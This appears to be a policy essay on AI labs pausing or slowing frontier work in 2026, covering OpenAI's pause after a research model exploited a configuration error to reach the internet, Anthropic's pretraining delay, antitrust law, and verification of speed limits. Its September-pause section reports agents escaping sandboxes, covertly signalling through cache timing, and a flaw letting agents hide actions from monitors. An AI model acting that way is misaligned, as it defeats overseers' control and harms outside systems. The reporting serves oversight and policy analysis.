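OpenAI's rivals did not wait for it, and Anthropic released Opus 5 three days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face intrusion. But the pause doesn't seem to have delayed OpenAI's own flagship much, since the company began rolling out Astra 16 days after announcing the pause. OpenAI might have released Astra earlier without the pause, but nobody outside the company has seen the schedule it had before the intrusion.

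The September pause was shorter but covered more of the company's work. It began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models and running them internally with tools. Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 two days later.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems, and they found previously unknown flaws in open-source software as well as mistakes in OpenAI's settings. Some agents got out of their sandboxes and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI says that none found an easy way to get online while hiding their activity from its monitors. Campbell reports that supposedly isolated agents learned to signal to each other by changing how quickly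 data loaded from a processor's memory cache.

This work also helped outsiders, because one of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and could have let an attacker run code on other people's systems. Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying error in February without knowing it was dangerous, but they didn't release a new version until OpenAI told them of the danger.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and disclosed this on 23 October. A rival that slowed down during those three weeks because it believed OpenAI was still paused would have been mistaken. Outside evidence that OpenAI fixed its safeguards is also limited. A pilot review by METR and Redwood Research earlier in the year had found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed all the flaws that affected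 its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

OpenAI kept training offline after the pause ended, and says it will continue until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". Campbell notes that it hasn't described what those safeguards would look like. OpenAI also says that training and most evaluations don't need the live internet. If that is right, offline training is the most durable of its precautions partly because it is one of the less disruptive.

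### A finished model and an unstarted one

In late September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits its users set. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, still gave Astra as an example of a model the company was holding back, and added that the company's new requirements slow the pace of releases.

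A finished model loses value while it is withheld, since one that would have led the field in October may look ordinary by January. OpenAI has also already paid for the training, so withholding the model is a costlier signal than postponing a training run that hasn't started. But OpenAI could still study the model and use what it learned in a successor, and its customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also published figures showing how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, had improved over time, despite the competitive value of that information. OpenAI treats perplexity as the nearest thing to a model's IQ.

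Anthropic's delay came earlier in the process, before pretraining began. In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur reports that the company moved the start of pretraining from November to January to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Dozens of technical staff had already moved to safety and security work, mainly from the teams that train and run models, and more than 100 others were to follow, including some senior team leaders. Anthropic had also found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

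These staff moves may slow Anthropic more than the six-week delay does. A company can make up for part of a late start by buying more computing power, but an engineer who spends the winter securing a computing cluster isn't improving the next model's training. Some of the delay may not matter, because the company can prepare the later stages of training while it waits.

StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement to the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One commenter asked how anyone could know whether it was genuine, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and already planned to use its processors for later stages of training. Another replied that if such a public claim were false, a whistleblower would probably come forward. Anthropic is now a listed company, so its shareholders could also sue over a misleading statement.

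These arguments make an outright lie unlikely, but they don't address the first commenter's point. To measure the delay, someone would need Anthropic's training schedule from before the decision. The company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, who might be able to see that schedule.

It is too early to know what rivals will do with the six weeks. According to another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, OpenAI had slowed by a similar amount that autumn, so Anthropic may have lost less ground to its closest competitor than it would have a year before.

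### What did slowing down cost?

OpenAI says that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but doesn't give the cost in money, lost customers or delayed releases. The phrase appears in an argument for shared standards that would protect cautious companies from losing business, so OpenAI had a reason to emphasise the cost. Still, 11 days without frontier training were plausibly expensive, because the company pays for most of its computing power whether or not it uses it.

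Monitoring, one of OpenAI's permanent safeguards, adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, though the figure varies a lot between workloads. With a fixed number of processors for this work, the company can do only 1/1.2, or about 83%, of what it did before. Over a year, the missing 17% is equivalent to losing about nine weeks. The August and September pauses, which made the news, add up to 25 days, or less than four weeks. On these figures, monitoring takes more time from OpenAI in a year than the two pauses did. The comparison is rough, since monitoring slows only some of OpenAI's work, and a pause also leaves researchers waiting.

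Whether a delay would put Anthropic behind its competitors depends on the size of its lead. If a company releases its next model six weeks late, a seven-week lead shrinks to one week, while a three-week lead becomes a three-week deficit. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial". But the lead has changed hands so often that falling behind for one release hasn't meant staying behind.

There is little information about how customers react to a slowdown. Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the companies' pledges to slow down had worried some start-ups that depend on their models. A start-up that has promised its clients a better product next spring has good reason to worry that its supplier may not deliver the model. Worried customers haven't necessarily left, though, and they have few alternatives if both leading suppliers are slowing down.

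No one has measured how much market share either company lost by pausing. OpenAI reported growth over a period after Astra's launch that included the September pause, but that doesn't show the pause was harmless. Customers were buying a model that OpenAI had already trained, so any harm to sales would appear only when the next model came late.

No one has measured how the delay affected Anthropic's share price either. The announcement came on the seventh day of trading, so there was hardly a normal price to compare against. In the same essay, Amodei asked for laws that would let regulators block releases, so a fall could have reflected fear of those laws instead of the delay. Comparing the shares with those of other AI companies over the following days would show how investors expected the delay to affect profits, but not its actual effect on them.

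Anthropic's decision to hold back in 2022 is the case with the longest track record. It let a competitor define the market and get millions of people used to its product, and Anthropic probably gave up a lot of early revenue. Four years later, Anthropic completed its record share sale. So a company can hold back for about a year and remain at the frontier, at least when the market is young. This doesn't show that a company could do the same now, when hundreds of billions of dollars are committed to computing power and investors expect growth.

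These cases fit poorly with the strictest version of the Moloch argument, in which any company that stops alone loses its place. OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their most important work for a few weeks without losing theirs. Neither has gone a year without a new frontier model while its rivals continued, which would be a much harder test.

### The race to the top

Amodei (2026) thinks a careful company can both survive and influence its competitors. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* describes a "Race to the Top", in which a developer shows that responsible practices are possible and uses competition to make others adopt them. Amodei stresses that this doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

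Amodei's main example is recruitment. Many people join Anthropic because of a practice they consider responsible. When a candidate accepts a job, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. After a few such messages, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

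The mechanism is believable because skilled researchers are scarce and can choose between employers. But Amodei is describing his own company's influence, and he doesn't name a practice or show that a rival adopted it for this reason. Safety frameworks are a possible example. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Governments were pressing companies for such policies at the same time, so it's hard to tell whether the rivals were responding to Anthropic or to governments.

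Imitation can also spread weaker promises. If rivals copied Anthropic's 2023 policy because it was respected, they might also copy its 2026 decision to drop the pledge to pause. Recruitment should work against this if candidates care about the pledge, but they can reject a company over a change only if they know about it and understand it.

Amodei admits that the strategy works better for the leading company, which can do more to pull others up, but that being ahead also accelerates the whole field. He says the strategy still works to some extent from behind. Anthropic has tried to balance these effects for six years, he writes, and has made mistakes, but has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission.

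In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that competitors follow Anthropic when it raises safety standards, but thinks that even what Anthropic considers the highest standard is still badly inadequate. He sees the company as racing towards both superintelligence and better safety, and drawing others into both races. If Anthropic can also get competitors to improve safety without having the most advanced AI, it has less reason to lead the race to superintelligence.

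Mowshowitz likes the recruiting method, but he thinks a candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic may mention a practice because the company admires it, and a rival could then overestimate how much applicants care. He also thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, and sometimes doesn't. At other times, in his view, circumstances force its decision in ways that outsiders can't easily see.

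### When is stopping alone a bad bet?

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post uses hypothetical odds to defend Anthropic's refusal to stop by itself. Suppose things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds the most powerful AI quickly, but only a 60% chance if a competitor does. Stopping alone then looks like a mistake, because it leaves the competitor to build that AI.

The argument leaves out how Anthropic's presence affects everyone else. Let *q* be the chance that it finishes first if it continues, and let *d* be the number of percentage points by which its participation lowers everyone's chance of a good outcome, because a faster race leaves less time for safety. If it stops, the chance is 60%. If it continues, the chance is

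60 + 20*q* − *d*

so continuing is better only if 20*q* is greater than *d*. With a one-in-three chance of finishing first, Anthropic should continue if it makes the race less than about 6.7 points more dangerous for everyone.

The race to the top strengthens the case for continuing. If Anthropic's example raises a rival's chance of a good outcome by three points, from 60% to 63% before allowing for the extra speed, the limit on *d* rises to about 8.7 points. Nobody has measured this gain or *d*, and Mowshowitz would estimate a smaller gain and probably a larger *d* than Amodei would. The two could therefore agree on the reasoning and still disagree about what Anthropic should do.

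A company can also slow down, an option the commenter leaves out when comparing building AI quickly with stopping. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, but he still delayed a model. A six-week delay lowers *q* a little if rivals keep going, but the security work may raise the 80% and make the weights harder to steal. So a short delay can be worth taking alone, even for someone who is sure that stopping would be a mistake.

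### Caution, image or money

Some observers suspect that the companies slow down for other reasons. Siegler's *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026) lists three cynical explanations for the pauses that summer: the leading companies want to shut out newcomers, they want to control their spending before selling shares, or they have run out of computing power. Siegler also allows that they may be frightened by what they see in their newest models.

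A pause by itself gives smaller rivals time to catch up. It would help the leaders only if it led to rules that those rivals couldn't afford to follow. Amodei does connect the pause to new laws. He presents Anthropic's voluntary steps as a demonstration of its belief in the laws he proposes, so he openly wants the delay to influence people. Whether those laws would favour Anthropic depends on their content, and the delay could improve security either way.

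A two-week pause probably saves little on computing power, because it doesn't change a developer's long-term commitments. OpenAI also spent heavily on its investigation, and says securing its research systems involved great cost and delay. A company trying to look profitable before a share sale would have found cheaper ways to do it.

The third reading is harder to dismiss. A company that is short of processors loses little by postponing a large training run, because it couldn't have done all its planned work anyway, and it can take credit for caution. Anthropic could settle whether this was true of its own delay by letting its embedded evaluators publish what it had reserved its processors for in November and how it actually used them until January.

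## Can rivals agree to slow down together?

A developer that could rely on its rivals to wait could test for three more months without losing its place. An agreement can provide that assurance only if it does five things:

- define a limit clearly enough that everyone can tell when a company has crossed it;
- detect breaches;
- make a breach cost more than it gains;
- comply with the law;
- cover enough of the companies and countries that could otherwise take the lead.

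In a stag hunt, detection may be enough, because it shows each developer that the others are waiting. In a prisoner's dilemma, the agreement also needs a penalty, and it holds only if

*d* × *F* > *B*

where *d* is the chance of detection, *F* the penalty and *B* the gain from a breach.

Existing laws suggest how large *F* might be. Under the EU AI Act, the maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's recent revenue rate of $68 billion a year, 3% is about $2 billion. If skipping a three-month delay saves the company $1.7 billion, as in the earlier example, that fine deters it only if the chance of detection is above about 83%. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, which wouldn't deter such a breach even if detection were certain.

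Neither law limits the speed of development. Both, like Illinois' SB 315, affect the race mainly by giving the frontier developers they cover common duties, so a careful company isn't the only one paying for the precautions they require.

### The proposals of 2026

On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, including senior executives, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They didn't propose a limit, but the statement is some evidence that people at competing companies would like a way to slow down together, which is one of the conditions for a Moloch problem. It is weaker evidence about the companies themselves, since employees don't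 set release dates.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further on 6 September. He argued that developers couldn't keep scaling up at maximum speed for much longer, and wanted auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce safety standards, according to Mink's *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*.

Six days later, Amodei (2026) set out three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He argued that slowing down had made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from their misbehaviour. He thought that with current models, researchers would have plenty to do with an extra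 year or two.

Later that month, the United States and China agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on further talks. On 29 September, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, suggested in 2025 that countries set up a monitoring body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Its inspectors could detect breaches without depending on one company's goodwill, but governments would first have to agree on what counts as a breach.

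On 30 November, Amodei published five principles for legislation, and Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. The table compares the main proposals on four of the tests.

| Proposal | Limit | How others would detect a breach | What a breach would cost | Who is covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' statement, July | None yet | Tools still to be built | Nothing yet | Nobody yet |
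| Amodei's three steps, September | Rate of progress, to be agreed | Evaluators inside each company | Mainly reputation, until governments act | Democratic countries first |
| US–China dialogue, September | None | Each side reports incidents | Diplomatic trust | Two governments |
| White House Accord, September | No limit on speed | External auditor | Reputation | Six American companies |
| Amodei's five principles, November | A waiting period and capability thresholds | Evaluators and mandatory tests | Officials could block a model | Frontier developers under American law |
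| OpenAI's evolving limits, November | Capability thresholds, to be agreed | Shared measurements, with no verifier chosen | Undecided | Every frontier developer that agrees |

### How a waiting period would work

The most concrete limit Amodei proposes is on recursive self-improvement, in which developers use AI models to build better models, which then help build the next ones. In the full form of this process, a model would build its successor without human involvement. Amodei wants a speed limit to prevent that. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that a qualified agency could extend the wait.

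Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself and may lengthen it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The company can still use the new model for alignment and security work during those two weeks.

How much time a wait costs depends on how much better the new model is at research. Suppose the previous model works at half the new one's speed. If building the next model would take 120 days with the new model's help, a developer that waits 60 days gets 30 days' worth of the work done in the meantime. It then needs another 90 days, which makes 150 in total. If *W* is the length of the wait and *s* is the older model's speed as a share of the new one's, the developer loses

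*W* × (1 − *s*)

days, as long as the older model doesn't finish the work before the wait ends. The table uses these invented speeds to compare a developer whose research is slow with one whose research AI has greatly accelerated.

| Waiting period | Days to the next model, if the work takes 120 days | Days to the next model, if the work takes 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 30 |
| 14 days | 127 | 37 |
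| 60 days | 150 | 60 |
| 90 days | 165 | 60 |

A 60-day wait makes the slower schedule 25% longer and doubles the faster one. It therefore has the most effect when AI is speeding up research the most, which fits Amodei's comparison of it to a control rod in a reactor. But in the faster case, extending the wait to 90 days adds no further delay, because the older model has already finished the work by then. An agency that wanted a longer delay would have to restrict older models too.

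The calculation may also explain why Anthropic asks for stricter rules than the one it follows alone. On these assumptions, its own rule sets it back seven days, so it would keep most of its lead even if that lead were only seven weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would set it back 30 to 45 days, most of that lead, unless its rivals had to wait as well.

The limit would be hard to define precisely. A developer could improve its models in steps that are each too small to count as significant. It could also label capabilities research as safety work, since a tool that finds errors in training code can make the next model both safer and more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic decides for itself where safety work ends and capabilities work begins.

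The other principles would require a developer to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, whereas existing rules apply mostly to released products. The law would then come closer to covering the stage where the known harm began in 2026. Government testers or licensed outsiders would examine models. If safety had not kept up, officials could block what Amodei, quoted in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, calls "the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds", though someone would still have to choose those thresholds.

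### OpenAI's proposed yardstick

In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI proposes that developers pass such capability thresholds only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. The first set of safeguards would focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing. Developers would judge capability partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

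A model gives every possible next token a probability. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p* over a long text, so a lower score is better. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by Pachocki, gives scores that correspond roughly to the probabilities below, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
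|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began solving important open problems in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further major abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Small improvements in prediction have come with large changes in ability, but Pachocki stresses that nobody knew in advance which ability would appear at which score. He wants developers to agree on a score they won't pass until they can monitor models better, for example with a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. He hasn't set a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. The proposal also doesn't specify the monitoring milestone or who would verify it (IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026)).

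Pachocki acknowledges several problems with the measure. The first is that companies train on different data and test on different texts, which makes their scores hard to compare. OpenAI's published scores come from its internal code, which its rivals can't see. Even on the same text, the score depends on how a company divides the text into tokens. Suppose one model splits a passage into 250 tokens and scores 0.8 per token, while another splits it into 200 and scores 1.0. Both predicted the passage equally well, because both total scores are 200. Dividing the total score by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this, and a neutral body could keep a secret test text, but neither step would make the companies' training data alike.

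He also concedes that perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about, and that it misses improvements made after pretraining. The second weakness is serious for a safety limit. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress over those years, including models that reason at length before answering.

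Finally, he cautions that scores have an unknown floor because some text is impossible to predict. As models approach that floor, ever smaller improvements in score will represent larger gains in intelligence, so a limit that is slightly too loose could allow a big jump.

A binding limit would also give some developers a reason to do badly on the test. OpenAI now tries to get its score as low as possible, but a developer approaching a limit would want its model to score worse than its true ability. The developer could do this by leaving material resembling the test out of the training data. To catch this, a verifier would need to examine how the model was trained as well as how it scored.

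### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

Even if rivals agreed on a good limit, American competition law might forbid them from keeping to it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between companies that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, an approach called the rule of reason. But they condemn a few kinds of agreement automatically, including agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause has the same form, because companies would promise each other not to develop or release products. If a court treated the pause as an output restriction, the companies couldn't defend themselves by showing that the products were dangerous.

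The rule of reason might not protect them either. An engineers' association once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a pause meant to prevent a catastrophe, but a company would have to risk years of litigation to find out.

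The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a safety test stops work on it, and other developers stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. The legal risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to stop, higher if each signs a contract with the same auditor, and highest if they sign a formal agreement with each other. Commitments, inspections and penalties make an agreement more reliable, but they also help a prosecutor prove that it exists.

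Other lawyers are more optimistic. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and promote competition. John Bergmayer, of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, thinks developers have put themselves in a difficult position by talking about slowing down, when they could have emphasised joint safety protocols and treated delayed releases as a side-effect (Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*).

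Clubic also describes a European case that shows how a safety agreement can do harm. Carmakers worked together on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to clean exhaust gases more thoroughly than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion. A common standard for AI developers should therefore be a minimum, because if they all promised to test for exactly 12 weeks, a company that would otherwise have tested for 20 might stop early.

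American officials say companies can already do some of this. Stanley Woodward, who heads the antitrust division, offered to meet any laboratory with a concrete concern, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. A 2014 government statement supports sharing technical information about cyber threats, but it doesn't settle whether rivals may coordinate how fast they develop AI or when they release it. OpenAI's top lobbyist said the company needed no waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google, while Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations (The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). By October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown (Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

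New guidance would be the smallest change. The government withdrew its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them when AI Central published *The “Safety” Cartel*. Federal agencies could promise to judge a pacing agreement by its harms and benefits. But state attorneys general could still sue, and so could private plaintiffs, who can claim triple damages. Congress could write a waiver that protected companies from those lawsuits too. An existing law on joint research offers only partial protection, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*.

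A law that required every frontier developer to wait would largely remove the problem, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. This gives Amodei's November principles an advantage over an agreement between companies. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*, the new Democratic majority in Congress improves the chances of such a law, although Trump could veto it.

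### Checking a rate that nobody can see

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. It allowed tests underground, which other countries couldn't detect from a distance. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* uses this history to criticise Amodei for choosing the SALT agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union as a precedent for an AI speed limit. SALT limited missiles, which satellites could count, but a data centre where an AI system is training its successor looks much the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

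A rate is also harder to verify than a number. An inspector can count missiles in one visit, but to measure self-improvement, they have to know how capable the models were at two times and how much of the change came from AI. A company could distort either measurement, for instance by keeping its best model out of the test.

Governments could instead cap the computing power used in a training run and keep track of the chips, since large data centres are hard to hide. But better methods let a developer get more from the same chips. If efficiency doubled every year, after three years a run at the cap would achieve as much as a run eight times larger would have at the start. The cap would have to fall as methods improved, and inspectors would again need to know what was happening inside the companies.

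Embedded evaluators are meant to solve this problem. Since mid-October, six METR researchers have had employee-like access at Anthropic, according to Punto Informatico. Evaluators like these could compare a company's promises with its training schedules and code records. To check the 14-day wait, for example, they could look at which model wrote each change to the research software. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei says such evaluators should also report incidents and examine how companies train their models.

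METR has shown that outsiders with access to an AI company can estimate how fast it is improving its models. Using Anthropic's internal data and staff interviews, METR found that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. But according to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. The redactions may protect legitimate secrets, but a rival has to trust METR's judgement without seeing much of the evidence behind it.

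Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Bank supervisors represent a government that can order a bank to change its practices, whereas METR works at Anthropic by invitation. Evaluators without legal powers can still detect a breach and tell the public, but it would be up to customers, employees or investors to penalise the company. The arrangement would also be hard to extend to China, because an American evaluator at DeepSeek, or a Chinese one at Anthropic, would see the methods that each country is trying to keep from the other.

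### Would limits on internet access be easier to agree on?

Rivals could agree on what their models may connect to without agreeing to slow development. The simplest rule would keep models off live networks during training and dangerous tests. OpenAI has adopted much of this rule for training, and Anthropic has done so for evaluations, without any agreement between them. If OpenAI is right that this work rarely needs the live internet, a company would gain relatively little by breaking the rule, unless it wanted its agents to practise complex web research.

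A limit on internet access is easier to define than a limit on the rate of self-improvement, but it would have to cover indirect routes. A company that banned browsers but left a package service connected to the internet would repeat OpenAI's mistake. Evaluators could test the limit by having agents try to get around it, as OpenAI did during its September pause.

Breaches may also leave evidence outside the company. Agents that get online send requests to other people's computers, much as an atmospheric nuclear test sends fallout across borders. But the evidence only helps if somebody recognises it. Services Australia had records of an intrusion on its system but didn't know about the intrusion until OpenAI wrote to the agency.

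Identifying agents to websites would help. Many sites already publish a file called robots.txt that lists the pages automated visitors should avoid, but visitors can ignore it and don't have to prove who they are. A stronger method is to sign web requests cryptographically, as OpenAI's ChatGPT agent does, so that a site can confirm where the requests came from. If all developers did this, the teacher with the chemistry wiki could block a company's agents or at least know whom to contact.

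If only one company identifies its agents, it may be at a disadvantage, because some sites will block them and let rivals' disguised agents through. A common rule would remove that disadvantage among the companies that followed it. The rule wouldn't identify an agent that had escaped a sandbox and was hiding its origin, but if a developer's authorised agents always signed their traffic, investigators could more easily spot unsigned traffic from the developer's computers.

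Staged access would be harder to agree on. A developer could give each new model only stored pages at first, then approved websites, and later logged-in accounts. Companies already limit access by customer. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November only to vetted organisations, while selling the related Fable 5.2 more widely. But a travel office needs an agent that can make bookings now, so a company that skipped a stage could win its business. An agreement to delay that product would also look more like an illegal output restriction than an agreement on how to secure a test would.

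Incident reporting takes developers the least time. SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's emergency services office, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The EU's voluntary code of practice for developers of the most capable models sets a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI took 83 days to tell Services Australia about the intrusion. Neither set of rules would necessarily have helped the agency. California's definition covers deaths, injuries, catastrophic risks and some cases of models deceiving their developers, so a less harmful intrusion might not count. Reporting an incident to a government office also doesn't guarantee that the affected website's owner will hear about it.

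Rules on internet access would reduce the kind of harm that connected systems did to outsiders during training and testing in 2026. They would do little about a model that becomes dangerous through better reasoning, since a company can train it offline and connect it later. People worried mainly about superintelligence would still want a limit on capabilities.

### Who would benefit from the rules?

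The economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit, a process now called regulatory capture. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, sees a warning sign when companies seek both new rules and an antitrust exemption. He said they were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge." Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, made a similar complaint. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) questions the timing of Anthropic's earlier call for a slowdown, which came days after the company filed to sell shares.

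A safety rule could protect large companies by imposing fixed costs. If evaluators and paperwork cost every frontier developer $50 million a year, Anthropic would spend less than 0.1% of its revenue on them, while a challenger with revenue of $100 million would spend half. A government could reduce this effect by paying for the tests or exempting developers whose models are well behind the frontier. A waiting period, by contrast, slows most the company whose new model greatly speeds up its research. That company is likely to be a leader, so a waiting period would be a poor way to shut out challengers.

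Companies can also capture regulation by making it weak. *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) warned that the industry might support a federal law that required little more than disclosure and stopped states from demanding more. Amodei's November proposal avoids the worst of this. In passages quoted by Mowshowitz, he calls for a federal minimum that states could exceed in most areas and says compliance shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits.

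OpenAI's lobbying is less consistent with its proposals. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Brockman had been the biggest donor to Leading the Future, a political group that lobbies for policies friendly to the AI industry. In November, he co-signed the call for limits on superintelligence. He may have changed his mind, or he may prefer limits that the industry designs. The group's response to an enforceable bill would be better evidence than the donation or the essay.

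### The cost of waiting

Slower progress also delays AI's benefits. Amodei's father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If AI progress fell to 80% of its current pace, advances that would have taken five years would take six and a quarter. People could die during those extra 15 months of diseases that faster progress would have cured, even if the delay made everyone else safer.

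Supporters of pacing reply that people would keep the models they already use, and that doctors and scientists have barely begun to use them. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz thinks most people who signed the July statement want AI to advance at least as fast as their opponents want it to, and want to prevent only a far more extreme acceleration. If he is right, the two sides disagree mostly about how fast AI will advance without a limit.

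Others think pacing is too weak. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people build AI as quickly and easily as they can. He thinks developers should probably slow down now (Christiano and Wiblin, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, 2026). The AI Futures Project, a research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed banning superintelligence (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). For someone who accepts Christiano's estimate, 15 months is little to give up for even a modest reduction in risk, but someone who puts the risk at a fraction of a per cent may reasonably think it too much.

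### Companies and countries outside the agreement

A voluntary agreement to slow down leaves out any company that prefers to keep going. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argues that developers already have a strong incentive to fix their models' behaviour because customers won't buy a dangerous product. That incentive protects customers better than it protects outsiders such as Hugging Face. Unlike an agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic, a law could cover Meta without its consent.

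Open-weight models, whose numerical values anyone can download, are a harder case because their developers can't recall them or decide what they connect to. Rules on access would have to apply to whoever runs the agent. OpenAI expects open models to keep approaching the level of today's most capable models. Freedom Bunker reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model that Moonshot AI released in November, was only 0.6 points behind Astra on one index.

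Such models could also weaken Amodei's waiting period. A developer that couldn't yet use its own new model for research could use the best open one instead, which would raise *s* in the formula above. If the open model worked at 90% of the new model's speed, a 60-day wait would set the developer back only six days. The rule would still slow a developer whose private model was far ahead of every public one, which is the situation Amodei fears most.

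The largest gap in Amodei's proposed law is that it would bind American developers but not Chinese ones. In the example with a 60-day wait, an American developer takes 150 days instead of 120, which is 80% of its old pace. If all American developers slowed down that much and China didn't, a six-month American lead would last 30 months. In the faster example, where the wait halves the pace, the lead would last a year. A waiting period therefore gives governments some time to negotiate, but less if self-improvement speeds up.

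Amodei wants to extend that time with export controls, which makes Beijing less willing to cooperate. His September essay describes four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The New Indian Express notes that the third level would require a way to measure self-improvement, and nobody has built one. Sharing incident reports requires much less, because a report of an intrusion can leave out how the developer trained the model. Each government also wants to know when the other's agents have entered its computers.
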